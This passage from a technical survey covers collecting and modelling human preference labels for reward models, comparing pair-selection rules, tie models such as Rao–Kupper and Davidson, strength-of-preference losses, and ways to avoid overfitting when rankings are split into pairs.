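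They compared nine rules. The last two columns show the gain over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model. They treat policy differences below 0.8 points and reward model differences below 2 points as noise.

| Rule | Pair it selects | Responses judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
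| Random | Any two | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four and one of the other three | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | Large and small Qwen model | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain outcome | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | Two that may each be the best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its closest rival | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
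| DRTS | One that may be the best, one that may be the worst | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The last two rules are the team's own. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest value of

$$(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2) + b\,(u_1 + u_2),$$

where $\hat r$ is a response's predicted score, $u$ its uncertainty and $b$ a constant that sets the weight of the uncertainty. It trained a reward model at least as good as MaxMin's, while the judge read two responses per prompt instead of 30.

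DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on finding the best option with few comparisons. They find strong responses, but the gap between two strong responses is small, and both rules produced worse reward models than random selection. InfoMax tied for the worst policy but produced the fourth-best reward model. A developer who tests selection rules with DPO could therefore choose one that works poorly for reward models, or reject one that works well.

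The number of labels saved also depends on what the pairs are used for. With the team's own selection rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs trained a better policy than 60,000 random pairs, but a reward model needed about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on the full original dataset. On prompts from Skywork's collection, which its builders had curated for reward models, the original pairs were still better than any the pipeline selected.

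Generating 30 responses to each of some 60,000 prompts produces about 1.8 million responses, nearly all of which go unused. This makes sense if a doctor or a lawyer provides each label, but much less sense if the judge is a language model that costs about as much to run as the generators. The team suggests choosing which models to query before generating anything, but has not tested this.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, reach nearly the opposite recommendation about gaps. In their setting each prompt already has two responses, and the developer chooses which of these pairs to label. The goal is to predict the right winner for every pair in the collection. Their practical method picks the pair with the highest value of

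$$D - |\hat r_1 - \hat r_2|,$$

where $D$ is the margin of error on the estimated gap. Like DeltaUCB, the rule favors uncertain pairs, but it subtracts the estimated gap instead of adding it.

A wide margin of error does no harm if the winner is clear. If the estimated gap between two responses is 3, give or take 2, the first response is better. If it is 0.2, give or take 0.5, either could be better, even though this estimate is more precise. Zhao and Jun give an example with $d$ unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small gap $\epsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. A method that reduces every margin of error equally needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while theirs needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. For 15 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, that is 1,500 labels against 115, ignoring constants and logarithms.

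The experiments tested the rule on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, using a frozen 2-billion-parameter language model with a small trainable layer on top as the reward model. Labels were obtained in batches of 50, and results were averaged over 50 runs. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by the rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained on pairs chosen by five alternatives, including random selection. They also picked better responses in best-of-8 sampling on 1,000 new prompts, as scored by two larger reward models, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

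Always labeling the pair with the smallest estimated gap can fail, however. Zhao and Jun tested this rule on an artificial collection of 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, where the hard pairs were all much alike. The rule used its labels on the hard pairs, which gave little information about the rest, and it did far worse than the other methods, including a more elaborate version of Zhao and Jun's own.

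The two papers disagree less than their formulas suggest, because their tasks differ. Melikidze and colleagues label one pair for every prompt, chosen from 435 possible pairs, many of them between responses of very different quality. Zhao and Jun skip some prompts but cannot change the two responses to a prompt. A single label on a near-tie is close to a coin flip, but their theory also lets the developer collect fresh opinions on the same pair, which eventually resolves the near-tie.

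Which pairs to label also depends on how the reward model will be used. Best-of-N sampling from a single model requires fine distinctions between similar responses, so near-ties are relevant training data, while filtering a pool of good and terrible responses requires coarser distinctions. A sensible compromise is to choose pairs whose outcome is uncertain but which the judge is still likely to label correctly, and to include some random pairs in case the reward model's estimates are misleading.

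### Comparing responses to different prompts

Another way to widen the gap is to compare responses to different prompts, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proposes. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and that the average scores of the prompts also have a standard deviation of 1. The typical gap between two random responses then grows from 1.13 to 1.60. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge picks the better response in 77.8% of comparisons between prompts and in 72.5% of those within a prompt. (The paper's own figure for the second case is 67.5%, apparently because the calculation uses half the variance that its formula implies.)

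The paper proves that pairing responses across prompts makes labels at least as accurate on average as pairing them within prompts, under two assumptions. The scores for each prompt must follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak, and the judge's accuracy must rise with the gap at a diminishing rate. The result doesn't need the first assumption, which looks doubtful for a math problem, where responses are mostly either right or wrong and the scores have two peaks. If accuracy rises at a diminishing rate, the judge's shortfall from its maximum accuracy shrinks more and more slowly as the gap grows. By a classical theorem of Pólya's, any curve with this shape behaves like a measure of similarity, and average similarity is never lower within groups than between random members of all groups. The shortfall is therefore at least as large within prompts, whatever shape the distributions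 have.

The assumption about the judge is harder to accept. It implies that comparing a poem with a proof is no more difficult than comparing two poems if the gap in quality is the same. But people may not agree on what it means for a poem to be better than a proof. They also have to read two prompts instead of one, which adds work when prompts are long.

More accurate labels are also not necessarily more useful. In the example above, a reward model that scored every response by its prompt's average quality would still put 75% of the pairs between prompts in the right order. It would be useless for best-of-N sampling because it would give all responses to a prompt the same score. Comparisons between prompts are more useful to a developer who filters data across prompts, where score offsets between prompts matter.

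The proposal also conflicts somewhat with the same paper's advice to compare responses with similar scores. A wider gap between responses should help when a model's responses to each prompt are nearly identical, because comparisons within a prompt are then mostly guesswork. If the responses come from 30 different models, the gaps are already large enough, and a developer can widen them further by choosing which pair to label.

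Because datasets such as HelpSteer rate each response separately, a developer can form pairs across prompts without buying new labels. The judge never has to compare a poem with a proof directly, but a given rating has to mean the same thing for both.

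## Recording ties and strength of preference

When a developer samples several responses from one model, many are about equally good because the model draws on the same knowledge each time and tends to organize it the same way. Two responses may differ only in wording. Near-ties within a prompt also become more likely as K grows. If scores follow a bell curve, neighbors differ by an average of 0.69 standard deviations in a ranking of four and 0.37 in a ranking of nine. Tasks with a right answer produce exact ties. A model that solves a math problem 80% of the time will give two correct or two incorrect solutions in 68% of pairs.

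Tie rates vary widely between datasets, partly because the datasets define a tie differently. Kaufmann and colleagues report that 26% of the individual judgments in MultiPref are ties. In the legal dataset with 3,600 comparisons, about two thirds of the judgments were ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, used Llama 3 and Qwen 2 to look for ties among the more than 160,000 pairs in Anthropic's data. Llama 3 found 847 and Qwen 2 found 3,553, or about 2% of the pairs at most.

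Anthropic's crowdworkers had to pick the better reply in each pair. In one pair that Liu and colleagues discuss, a user asks for help with a running routine, and both replies ask what kind the user wants. A judge who must choose between such replies does so more or less at random, but the dataset records the choice just like a clear win. If many judges labeled the pair, each reply would get about half the votes. But most pairs have only one label, which a reward model can fit only by rewarding some accidental difference between the two texts.

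### Dropping ties or splitting them

OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's labelers to mark ties between responses of similar quality, then dropped the tied pairs before training the reward model. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues let contractors rate an answer as better, worse or equally good, and kept the ties as 50% soft labels. With $d$ as the gap between the two scores, the loss on a tie is then

$$-\tfrac12 \log \sigma(d) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-d),$$

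which is smallest when the scores are equal. This is the average of the losses for the two possible winners, so a soft label moves the scores exactly as a coin flip would on average, without the randomness. The WebGPT team also counted ties as half a win when it evaluated its models. For a model that wins 50% of comparisons, loses 20% and ties 30%, this gives a win rate of 65%, while excluding the ties would give 71%.

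Dropping ties does more damage when K is small. If a prompt has only two responses and they tie, dropping the tie removes the whole prompt, so the dataset covers fewer prompts. If a judge ranks four responses as A first, B and C tied, and D last, five of the six pairs remain after the tie is dropped. B and C both lose to A and beat D, so the remaining pairs still suggest that they are close.

Two responses can be tied in a dataset even when the judge preferred one of them. HelpSteer2's annotators, for example, often preferred one of two responses with equal ratings, so a 50% label would be wrong for those pairs.

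### Two models of ties

Statisticians have long had formulas that treat a tie as a third outcome. Write $\lambda_i = e^{r(x,y_i)}$ for the strength of a response. In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \nu\lambda_2}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2}{(\lambda_1+\nu\lambda_2)(\lambda_2+\nu\lambda_1)}.$$

The idea is that a judge cannot perceive very small differences and declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold of $\log \nu$. Davidson's model of 1970 uses

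$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}.$$

Davidson wanted the odds between the two responses, once ties are set aside, to be the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. Both models reduce to Bradley–Terry when ties are impossible, which means $\nu = 1$ for Rao–Kupper and $\nu = 0$ for Davidson. (Some papers write $2\nu$ where the Davidson formula above has $\nu$.)

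Suppose that equally good responses tie one time in three. This requires $\nu = 2$ in the Rao–Kupper model and $\nu = 1$ in Davidson's. If the first response scores 2 points higher, its strength is $e^2 \approx 7.39$ times that of the second. The Rao–Kupper probability of a tie is then $3 \times 7.39 / (9.39 \times 15.78)$, or 0.15. Davidson's is $2.72/11.11$, or 0.24. The models differ more as the gap widens:

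| Score gap | Tie probability, Rao–Kupper | Tie probability, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Davidson's model may therefore suit judges who sometimes declare a tie because they did not read closely, while Rao–Kupper suits judges who declare one only when they see no difference. A developer with repeat labels could check which curve fits better. The source of the responses also affects the tie rate, because it affects how much their scores vary. Under Rao–Kupper with $\nu = 2$, about 30% of pairs tie if the scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 17% if the standard deviation is 2.

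For more than two responses, *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) lets any group of responses share first place. The probability that a group of $t$ responses takes first place is proportional to $\delta_t$ times the geometric mean of their strengths, where $\delta_t$ sets how common ties of that size are and $\delta_1 = 1$. Three responses have seven possible outcomes: three outright winners, three two-way ties and one three-way tie. Applying the formula at each stage of the Plackett–Luce model gives a probability for a ranking with ties anywhere in it. The number of possible outcomes for first place grows quickly, from 15 for four responses to 511 for nine, but summing over them still takes little computation compared with running a language model on nine responses.

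### Effects on the scores

The gradient of the loss shows how each method treats a tie during training. Suppose a reward model scores one response 2 points above the other. The table shows how strongly each method pushes that gap wider (positive numbers) or narrower (negative numbers).

| Method | Judge picks the higher-scored response | Judge sees a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | +0.12 | 0 |
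| Forced choice | +0.12 | +0.12 or −0.88, at random |
| 50% soft label | +0.12 | −0.38 |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 2 | +0.21 | −0.72 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | +0.21 | −0.29 |

All three methods that use the tie push the gap towards zero, and the push disappears once the gap reaches zero. Rao–Kupper pushes hardest because it assigns a lower probability to a tie at this gap. If ties are dropped, the tied pair itself does nothing to correct the model's mistaken confidence.

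Soft labels and Davidson's model count ties in a similar way. Firth and colleagues point out that Davidson's estimates depend on each item's wins plus half its ties, along with the total number of ties. Soft labels also count a tie as half a win for each response. If judges compare every pair of a prompt's responses equally often and the scores can take any value, the two methods therefore rank the responses in the same order and differ only in the spacing between scores.

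The spacing can differ considerably between methods. The next table shows the gap that each method would estimate from unlimited judgments if the true gap were 2 and equal responses tied one time in three.

| Method | Judges follow Rao–Kupper | Judges follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 2.52 | 2.00 |
| Forced choice or 50% soft label | 1.83 | 1.31 |
| The tie model that judges follow | 2.00 | 2.00 |

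Liu and colleagues derive the bias for forced choices under the Rao–Kupper model, assuming that judges pick at random when they see a tie. The bias always shrinks the estimated gap between two responses, by at most $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$. This limit is 0.22 for $\nu = 2$ and 0.96 for $\nu = 5$, where equal responses tie two thirds of the time. Small gaps shrink by the largest proportion, about 11% for $\nu = 2$ and 44% for $\nu = 5$.

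Dropping ties loses information even if judges follow Davidson's model, in which case the remaining choices fit Bradley–Terry exactly. At a gap of 2, keeping the ties gives about a third more information about the size of the gap, because ties become rarer as the gap grows. At a gap of zero, ties add nothing to the estimate if the developer already knows $\nu$.

None of these distortions changes which of two responses has the higher score, so they do not affect best-of-N sampling. They matter in reinforcement learning, where the developer weighs score differences against drift from the reference model. Adjusting $\beta$, the strength of the penalty on drift, can only partly compensate, because the distortion is not the same for small and large score differences.

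### Experiments with ties

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested both tie models in DPO. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically against a reference translation. The best and worst formed a clear preference pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summarization, they used a DPO model to find the pair with the smallest gap for each prompt and treated it as a tie.

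Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response as the winner, made the policies worse at almost every level of drift from the reference model. Policies trained with the tie models reached about the same peak performance as those trained on clear pairs alone, with less drift. The experiment did not include soft labels, so it doesn't show whether the tie models' extra formulas are necessary.

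The clearest effect was on the score gaps between responses. Chen and colleagues used the trained policies to score new pairs of translations. After training only on clear pairs, the gaps for tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, and a gap that large implies near-certainty about the winner. After training with Rao–Kupper, the standard deviation was 1.3. Rao–Kupper also raised the share of ties that the policy recognized from 33% to 72%, but lowered the share of clear pairs it recognized from 87% to 75%. Dropping the ties was probably not the only cause of the overconfidence, since the clear pairs were the best and worst of 32 and included no moderate gaps.

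Liu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with the Rao–Kupper version of DPO on ties that Llama or Qwen had found. Because these ties were rare, the team built training sets with different proportions of them. The larger the proportion, the more often the policy beat one trained with ordinary DPO, and its advantage was clear when the set contained only ties. But on a tie, this version of DPO trains the policy to leave the relative odds of the two responses as they were, so a policy trained only on ties should hardly change. Ordinary DPO trains on an arbitrary winner for each tie, so the result may mainly mean that training on arbitrary winners is worse than not training. The team names the lack of human-labeled ties as its main limitation.

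The same paper proposes a correction for datasets that never recorded ties. It raised a small model's accuracy on Anthropic's test set from 53.3% to as much as 60.4%. However, the published algorithm seems to apply the correction in the wrong direction. In the example with a true gap of 2, forced choices lower the estimate to 1.83, and minimizing the algorithm's loss lowers it further, to 1.67. The improvement probably has some other cause.

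Ties have received more attention in reward models for video. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had annotators pass or fail individual videos based on problems such as deformed bodies, then paired the videos. A pass beats a fail, and two passes count as a tie. They reason that without ties, nothing keeps the scores of good videos close together, so the reward model may give a few of them very high scores for an irrelevant feature, which a policy can learn to produce.

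They trained three reward models and used each to train a video generator. The last column shows how realistic the people in the generated videos look. The generator scored 0.843 on this measure before this training.

| Training pairs | Treatment of ties | Reward model accuracy | Human fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass–fail | None | 77.6% | 0.869 |
| Pass–fail and pass–pass | 50% soft label | 78.3% | 0.900 |
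| Pass–fail, pass–pass and fail–fail | Explicit tie model | 77.8% | 0.870 |

The soft labels hardly changed the reward model's accuracy but led to a better generator. The third reward model also had 150,000 extra pairs of failed videos, so this comparison doesn't show that soft labels are better than an explicit tie model. One failed video can be much worse than another, so many of those ties were probably false. Lian and colleagues blame these pairs for the weaker result. They advise treating two passes as a tie only if passing means that the videos are equally good, not just good enough.

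Other developers use explicit tie models. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a video reward model with one because Bradley–Terry often puts a sizeable gap between the scores of tied videos. It sets the tie parameter to 5 by hand, as Liu and colleagues did. Estimating the parameter along with the scores would be better. In Davidson's model, the maximum-likelihood estimate makes the predicted number of ties equal the observed number.

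Keeping or dropping ties may make little difference when ties are few or the labels are otherwise clean. *RENEW* (2026) compared dropping ties with giving them 50% soft labels, using models that predict what happens next in simple puzzle games. The differences were small and inconsistent, and most were within the margin of error. A program supplied the labels, so they included none of the random choices that tired or indifferent people make.

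For language models, soft labels seem a reasonable default. They need no extra parameter, and they keep prompts that would otherwise drop out of the dataset. Their main drawback is that they compress the scores, and a developer can measure this compression on held-out comparisons.

### Strength of preference

Judges can report how strongly they prefer one response to another, with a tie as the weakest preference. If a judge strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C, although nobody compared them. Graded labels can therefore provide some of the information that a developer would otherwise get from more comparisons on the same prompt.

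One way to use a grade is to require a larger gap for a stronger preference, by subtracting a margin $m$ from the gap in the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big).$$

Meta used the four-step ratings it collected for Llama 2 to set a margin $m$, which the reward model's loss subtracts from the score difference between the chosen and rejected responses. The Rao–Kupper loss on a win has the same form, with $m = \log \nu$ for every pair. The developer has to choose the margin for a rating such as "slightly better", and the right value may differ between annotators.

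Kaufmann and colleagues avoid choosing these numbers. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts several comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. If $d_i$ is the gap between the chosen and rejected responses in comparison $i$, the probability of the order is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{e^{d_i}}{1+\sum_{j=i}^{m} e^{d_j}}.$$

This is the Plackett–Luce formula applied to gaps instead of responses. The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which is ranked last and so pushes all the real gaps to be positive. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. The comparisons can come from different prompts, because each prompt's free constant cancels when the gap is computed. They can also all come from one annotator, in which case "clear preference" need not mean the same thing to different annotators.

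The team tested three signs of strength on MultiPref. They sampled one of each pair's four judgments as the label and discarded it if it was a tie. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model, repeating each experiment 30 times:

| Sign of strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |
| Annotator's own rating, slight or clear | 53.2 |
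| Time the annotator took | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |

Measuring strength of preference by annotator agreement raised the score by 3 points, partly through gains in the benchmark's category for questions with several equally good answers. A model trained this way on about 30% fewer pairs matched the Bradley–Terry model trained on the full set. Using the annotators' own ratings of strength raised the score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. These ratings have only two levels, and slight preferences outnumbered clear ones, so a third of the comparisons could not be matched with one that had a different rating and gave the model no information about strength.

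On MultiPref, ordering comparisons by response time worked no better than ordering them at random. In simulations where faster choices did reflect stronger preferences, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. MultiPref's recorded times also include the time annotators spent rating several aspects of each response and writing justifications, so response time may still be useful where annotators only choose.

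On new pairs from MultiPref, even the random order beat Bradley–Terry, by 72.2% to 70.9%. Some of the loss's benefit on these pairs evidently comes from discouraging overfitting. Stopping the Bradley–Terry model after two passes over the data instead of three raised its accuracy to 74.2%, but lowered its RewardBench 2 score to 51.1.

The 30% saving is in pairs, not in human work. Measuring agreement took four judgments per pair, so the smaller dataset still required about 2.8 times as many judgments as the Bradley–Terry model used, which saw only one of the four votes for each pair. A fairer comparison would train that model on all four votes, for example with a soft label of 75% when three of four annotators agree. Agreement is a good sign of preference strength when a developer already has repeat labels, as in MultiPref. A developer starting without labels could instead use the same four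 judgments to label four different pairs, each on its own prompt.

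## Training on rankings without overfitting

Reward models can overfit when developers train on full rankings in the obvious way, by splitting them into pairs and shuffling the pairs from all prompts into one dataset. When OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data.

### Several updates from one response

In a ranking of K responses, each response belongs to K − 1 pairs. Shuffling spreads these pairs over different batches, so one pass through the data can update the model on the same response three times if K is four, and eight times if K is nine. Ouyang and colleagues found that training for more than one pass quickly led to overfitting, and they reasoned that repeating a response within a pass has the same effect.

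Repeating a response across several pairs lets the model memorize it. Suppose a judge ranked A above B and B above C. By the time A and C come up as a pair, the model may already have learned from the other pairs to score A high and C low. It then predicts the result without having learned what makes A better. The Bradley–Terry loss never quite reaches zero, so training still pushes the two scores further apart, and no other pair from the ranking contradicts the order. One mistake by the judge can also mislabel several pairs. If the judge puts the worst of nine responses first, eight of the 36 pairs are wrong.

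OpenAI's solution was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together. The model scores each response once, the training code computes the loss for every pair from those scores, and only then do the weights change. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the loss for one prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big).$$

Each batch contained 64 prompts, so it could hold up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 pairs. One pass over the roughly 33,000 prompts took only about 520 updates. Grouping also saves computation, since the model runs on nine responses instead of the 72 needed to process 36 pairs separately.

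Suppose the model scores four responses 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the judge ranks them in that order. The response with a score of 1 loses to the best one, which pushes its score down by 0.27. It beats the other two, which pushes its score up by 0.27 and 0.12. In a grouped batch, these add up to an upward push of 0.12, before dividing by the number of pairs. In a shuffled dataset, the three comparisons update the model at different times. Adam, the optimizer OpenAI used, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so several small updates can change the model more than one combined update would.

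The fraction in front of the sum gives every prompt the same weight. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four, because it has 36 pairs instead of 6. If half the prompts had nine responses and half had four, those with nine would supply 86% of the pairs.

Ouyang and colleagues report "much improved" validation accuracy and loss with the new procedure but give no figures. The procedure both grouped the pairs and averaged over them, so some of the improvement may have come from giving less weight to prompts with many responses rather than from the grouping.

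### Leaving out the implied pairs

A reward model for scientific ideas had the same problem. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists with recent preprints to rate five hypotheses that language models had proposed for the scientists' own research questions. The scientists rated each one from 1 to 9 on qualities such as novelty and feasibility. The team converted the ratings into pairs and trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher.

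Five hypotheses form ten pairs. When the training data included pairs whose result followed from other pairs, the model reached nearly 90% accuracy on the training data but less than 60% on the test data, where guessing would give 50%. The team then kept only four pairs per scientist, pairing the first hypothesis with the second, the second with the third, and so on. With these pairs, training and test accuracy stayed close, and test accuracy settled at about 61%.

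The gap therefore closed mainly because training accuracy fell. Predictions for new pairs improved only a little, although a model that has memorized less is probably also less overconfident. The experiment also doesn't show that transitivity itself caused the overfitting, because discarding pairs also reduced how often each hypothesis appeared, from four times in all ten pairs to once or twice in the remaining four. Keeping all ten pairs in one batch element, as OpenAI did, would have removed the repeated updates without discarding any pairs, but Bao and colleagues do not report trying it.

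Leaving out pairs has drawbacks that grouping avoids. The team describes the four pairs as consecutive pairs from each scientist's ranking, which suggests that each pair contains neighbors in rank. Neighbors are closest in quality and so the hardest to predict, which would lower training accuracy even if overfitting stayed the same. If the numbering instead followed the order of presentation, the four pairs would often leave part of the ranking undetermined. For example, if the first and third hypotheses both beat the second, nobody can infer whether the first or the third is better. Ties cause a similar problem because the team excluded tied pairs from training, so a tie in the middle of the chain of pairs leaves no link between the hypotheses above it and those below.

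Using only pairs of neighbors in rank also distorts the scores. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, work out which pairs one can keep from a Plackett–Luce ranking and still recover the true scores, given enough data. For each response, the pairs with lower-ranked responses must all have equal weight. Using every pair meets this condition, as does using only the pairs that include the top response, but using only neighbors does not.

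Suppose three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and −1. The best beats the worst in 88% of all rankings, but in only 81% of the rankings where the two are adjacent, because the middle response usually falls between them when the best ranks above the worst. Given unlimited rankings, a Bradley–Terry model fitted only to adjacent pairs would estimate the gap between best and middle as 0.76 and the gap between middle and worst as 0.84, when both are actually 1.

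A developer whose software accepts only separate pairs could therefore match the top response with each of the others. For five responses, this also gives four pairs without the distortion, although the top response appears in all four. If the software can group pairs by prompt, the developer has little reason to leave any pairs out.

### Fitting the whole ranking at once

Even in a grouped batch, the pairwise loss treats the pairs in a ranking as unrelated. The full-ranking loss is instead the negative logarithm of the ranking's Plackett–Luce probability, with one term for each choice the judge makes. For the four responses with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, the terms are 0.440 for choosing the best of four, 0.408 for the best of the remaining three and 0.313 for the better of the last two. They add up to 1.161, so the model gives this order a probability of 31%, compared with 4% if all orders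 were equally likely. The pairwise loss is 0.313 for each of the three pairs whose scores differ by 1, 0.127 for each of the two pairs that differ by 2 and 0.049 for the one pair that differs by 3. These six losses add up to 1.242 and average 0.207.

Summing the pairwise losses for four ranked responses treats the six pairs as separate contests with 64 possible combined outcomes. No ranking can produce 40 of those outcomes, so the sum does not correspond to the probability of a ranking. It therefore can't be compared with a loss computed from that probability. A developer should also check whether a reported pairwise loss is a sum or an average.

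The methods also respond differently when the judge disagrees with the model:

| Judge's ranking, shown by the model's scores | Full-ranking loss | Sum of pairwise losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, −1 | 1.16 | 1.24 |
| 1, 2, 0, −1 | 1.92 | 2.24 |
| 2, 0, 1, −1 | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| 2, 1, −1, 0 | 2.16 | 2.24 |

Swapping two neighbors always adds 1 to the pairwise sum, but it adds 0.76 to the full-ranking loss at the top of the ranking and 1.00 at the bottom. If the judge picks the response with a score of 1 as the best, the response with a score of 2 is then compared only with lower-scoring responses, so the next term in the full-ranking loss is small. No such term follows a swap at the bottom. The larger penalty there is a possible drawback of the full-ranking loss, because judges may take the least care over the worst responses.

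Splitting a ranking into pairs still works because, under Plackett–Luce, each pair on its own follows the Bradley–Terry formula. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) notes that splitting discards the dependence among pairs from the same ranking. Ignoring this dependence makes the estimated scores noisier but does not pull them away from the true ones.

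Both methods converge in the linear setting that Zhu and colleagues study, but the full-ranking estimate has lower variance in the limit of many rankings if judges follow the Plackett–Luce model. This lower variance is a general property of maximum likelihood, which uses the probability of the judge's full ranking.

Their guarantees for a limited number of rankings seem to favor pairs. With $n$ rankings and $d$ features, and leaving out a regularization term, the error stays below the following limits with probability $1-\delta$:

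$$\text{pairs: } \frac{C}{\gamma_2}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \text{full rankings: } \frac{C K^2}{\gamma_K}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_K$ depend on how large the rewards can be. The factor $K^2$ multiplies the limit for full rankings by 16 for four responses and by 81 for nine. But these are upper limits, and the actual error can be far lower. Zhu and colleagues think the extra factor probably comes from a loose proof. A larger $K$ should not make the full-ranking estimate worse, since ranking nine responses gives more information than ranking four.

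Their simulation supports the result for many rankings. It used three randomly drawn features and between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses each. Both estimates improved with more data, but the full-ranking estimate had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for nine responses than for four. However, the simulated judges followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly, and a language model learns its own features instead of receiving three fixed ones.

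The size of the advantage is easy to calculate when a single feature affects the reward equally for every prompt and its effect is small enough that all orders are about equally likely. For that case, the table shows how many separate comparisons, each between two new responses, would estimate the effect as precisely as one ranking does.

| Part of the ranking that the loss uses | Formula | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 9 |
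|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best response | $2(1-\frac1K)$ | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| All pairs, treated as unrelated | $\frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}$ | 1 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Full ranking | $2(K-1-\frac12-\dots-\frac1K)$ | 1 | 3.8 | 12.3 |

Splitting each ranking into pairs requires about 6% more rankings to match the full-ranking loss with four responses per prompt, and 14% more with nine. This difference is small compared with the effects of noisy labels or poorly chosen prompts. The 36 pairs from nine responses carry only about as much information as 11 independent comparisons, so a margin of error that treats the pairs as independent would be too small by a factor of 1.8.

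Most of the information in a ranking comes from the order below first place. The choice of the best response never gives more information than two comparisons, however many responses the judge sees. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves a similar limit for a different task, finding the best of many options by repeatedly showing a judge a small group. Larger groups reduce the number of rounds by more than a constant factor when the judge ranks the top few options in each group, but not when the judge names only the winner.

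The small gain from full rankings may disappear if judges don't follow the Plackett–Luce model. Zhao and Xia also consider judges whose perception of each response varies along a bell curve. Yan and Yoo's hypothetical survey respondents were of this kind, and their estimated preferences shrank when full rankings were fitted. For such judges, Zhao and Xia recommend using all pairs, weighting them equally, and applying a formula to each pair that matches the bell curve. The Bradley–Terry formula is close to this formula, so the pairwise loss should be less sensitive to this error than the full-ranking loss.

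*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) directly compares two losses for learning from rankings, using simulated robot arms trained to handle objects. An AI judge ranked sets of three, four or five images of the arm by progress on the task. One reward model learned from these rankings with the Plackett–Luce loss, and another from all the pairs in the rankings with the Bradley–Terry loss. Both used the same ranking sizes and the same number of requests to the judge.

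In each of the three tasks, at least one ranking size with the Plackett–Luce loss did about as well as the other methods or better, and the best setting succeeded 86% of the time. But this compares the best of three ranking sizes with the alternatives, and in two tasks one of the two ranking-based methods had the highest success rate. The results do not establish that either loss is better in general. Katkuri and colleagues also summarize theoretical work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which splitting rankings into pairs was faster and performed better in experiments. But they cite a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that favors Plackett–Luce. When preferences are nearly certain, a small change in one probability can cause large changes in others, and the Plackett–Luce model is less vulnerable to this than Bradley–Terry.

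When the reward model is a language model, both losses need the same K scores, and computing either loss from them takes almost no compute. The pairwise loss is a sensible default because it can handle ties and missing comparisons without a new formula. The full-ranking loss seems worth trying when K is large and the judges are consistent. Because it uses a whole ranking at a time, it also prevents the shuffling of comparisons that caused InstructGPT's overfitting.

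### Weights, epochs and test sets

Grouping each prompt's pairs in one update takes more memory, because a batch of 64 prompts can contain 576 responses. To use less memory, a developer can process the prompts a few at a time and add up the gradients, as long as the weights change only after the whole batch. Splitting one prompt's pairs between two updates would bring back some of the repetition.

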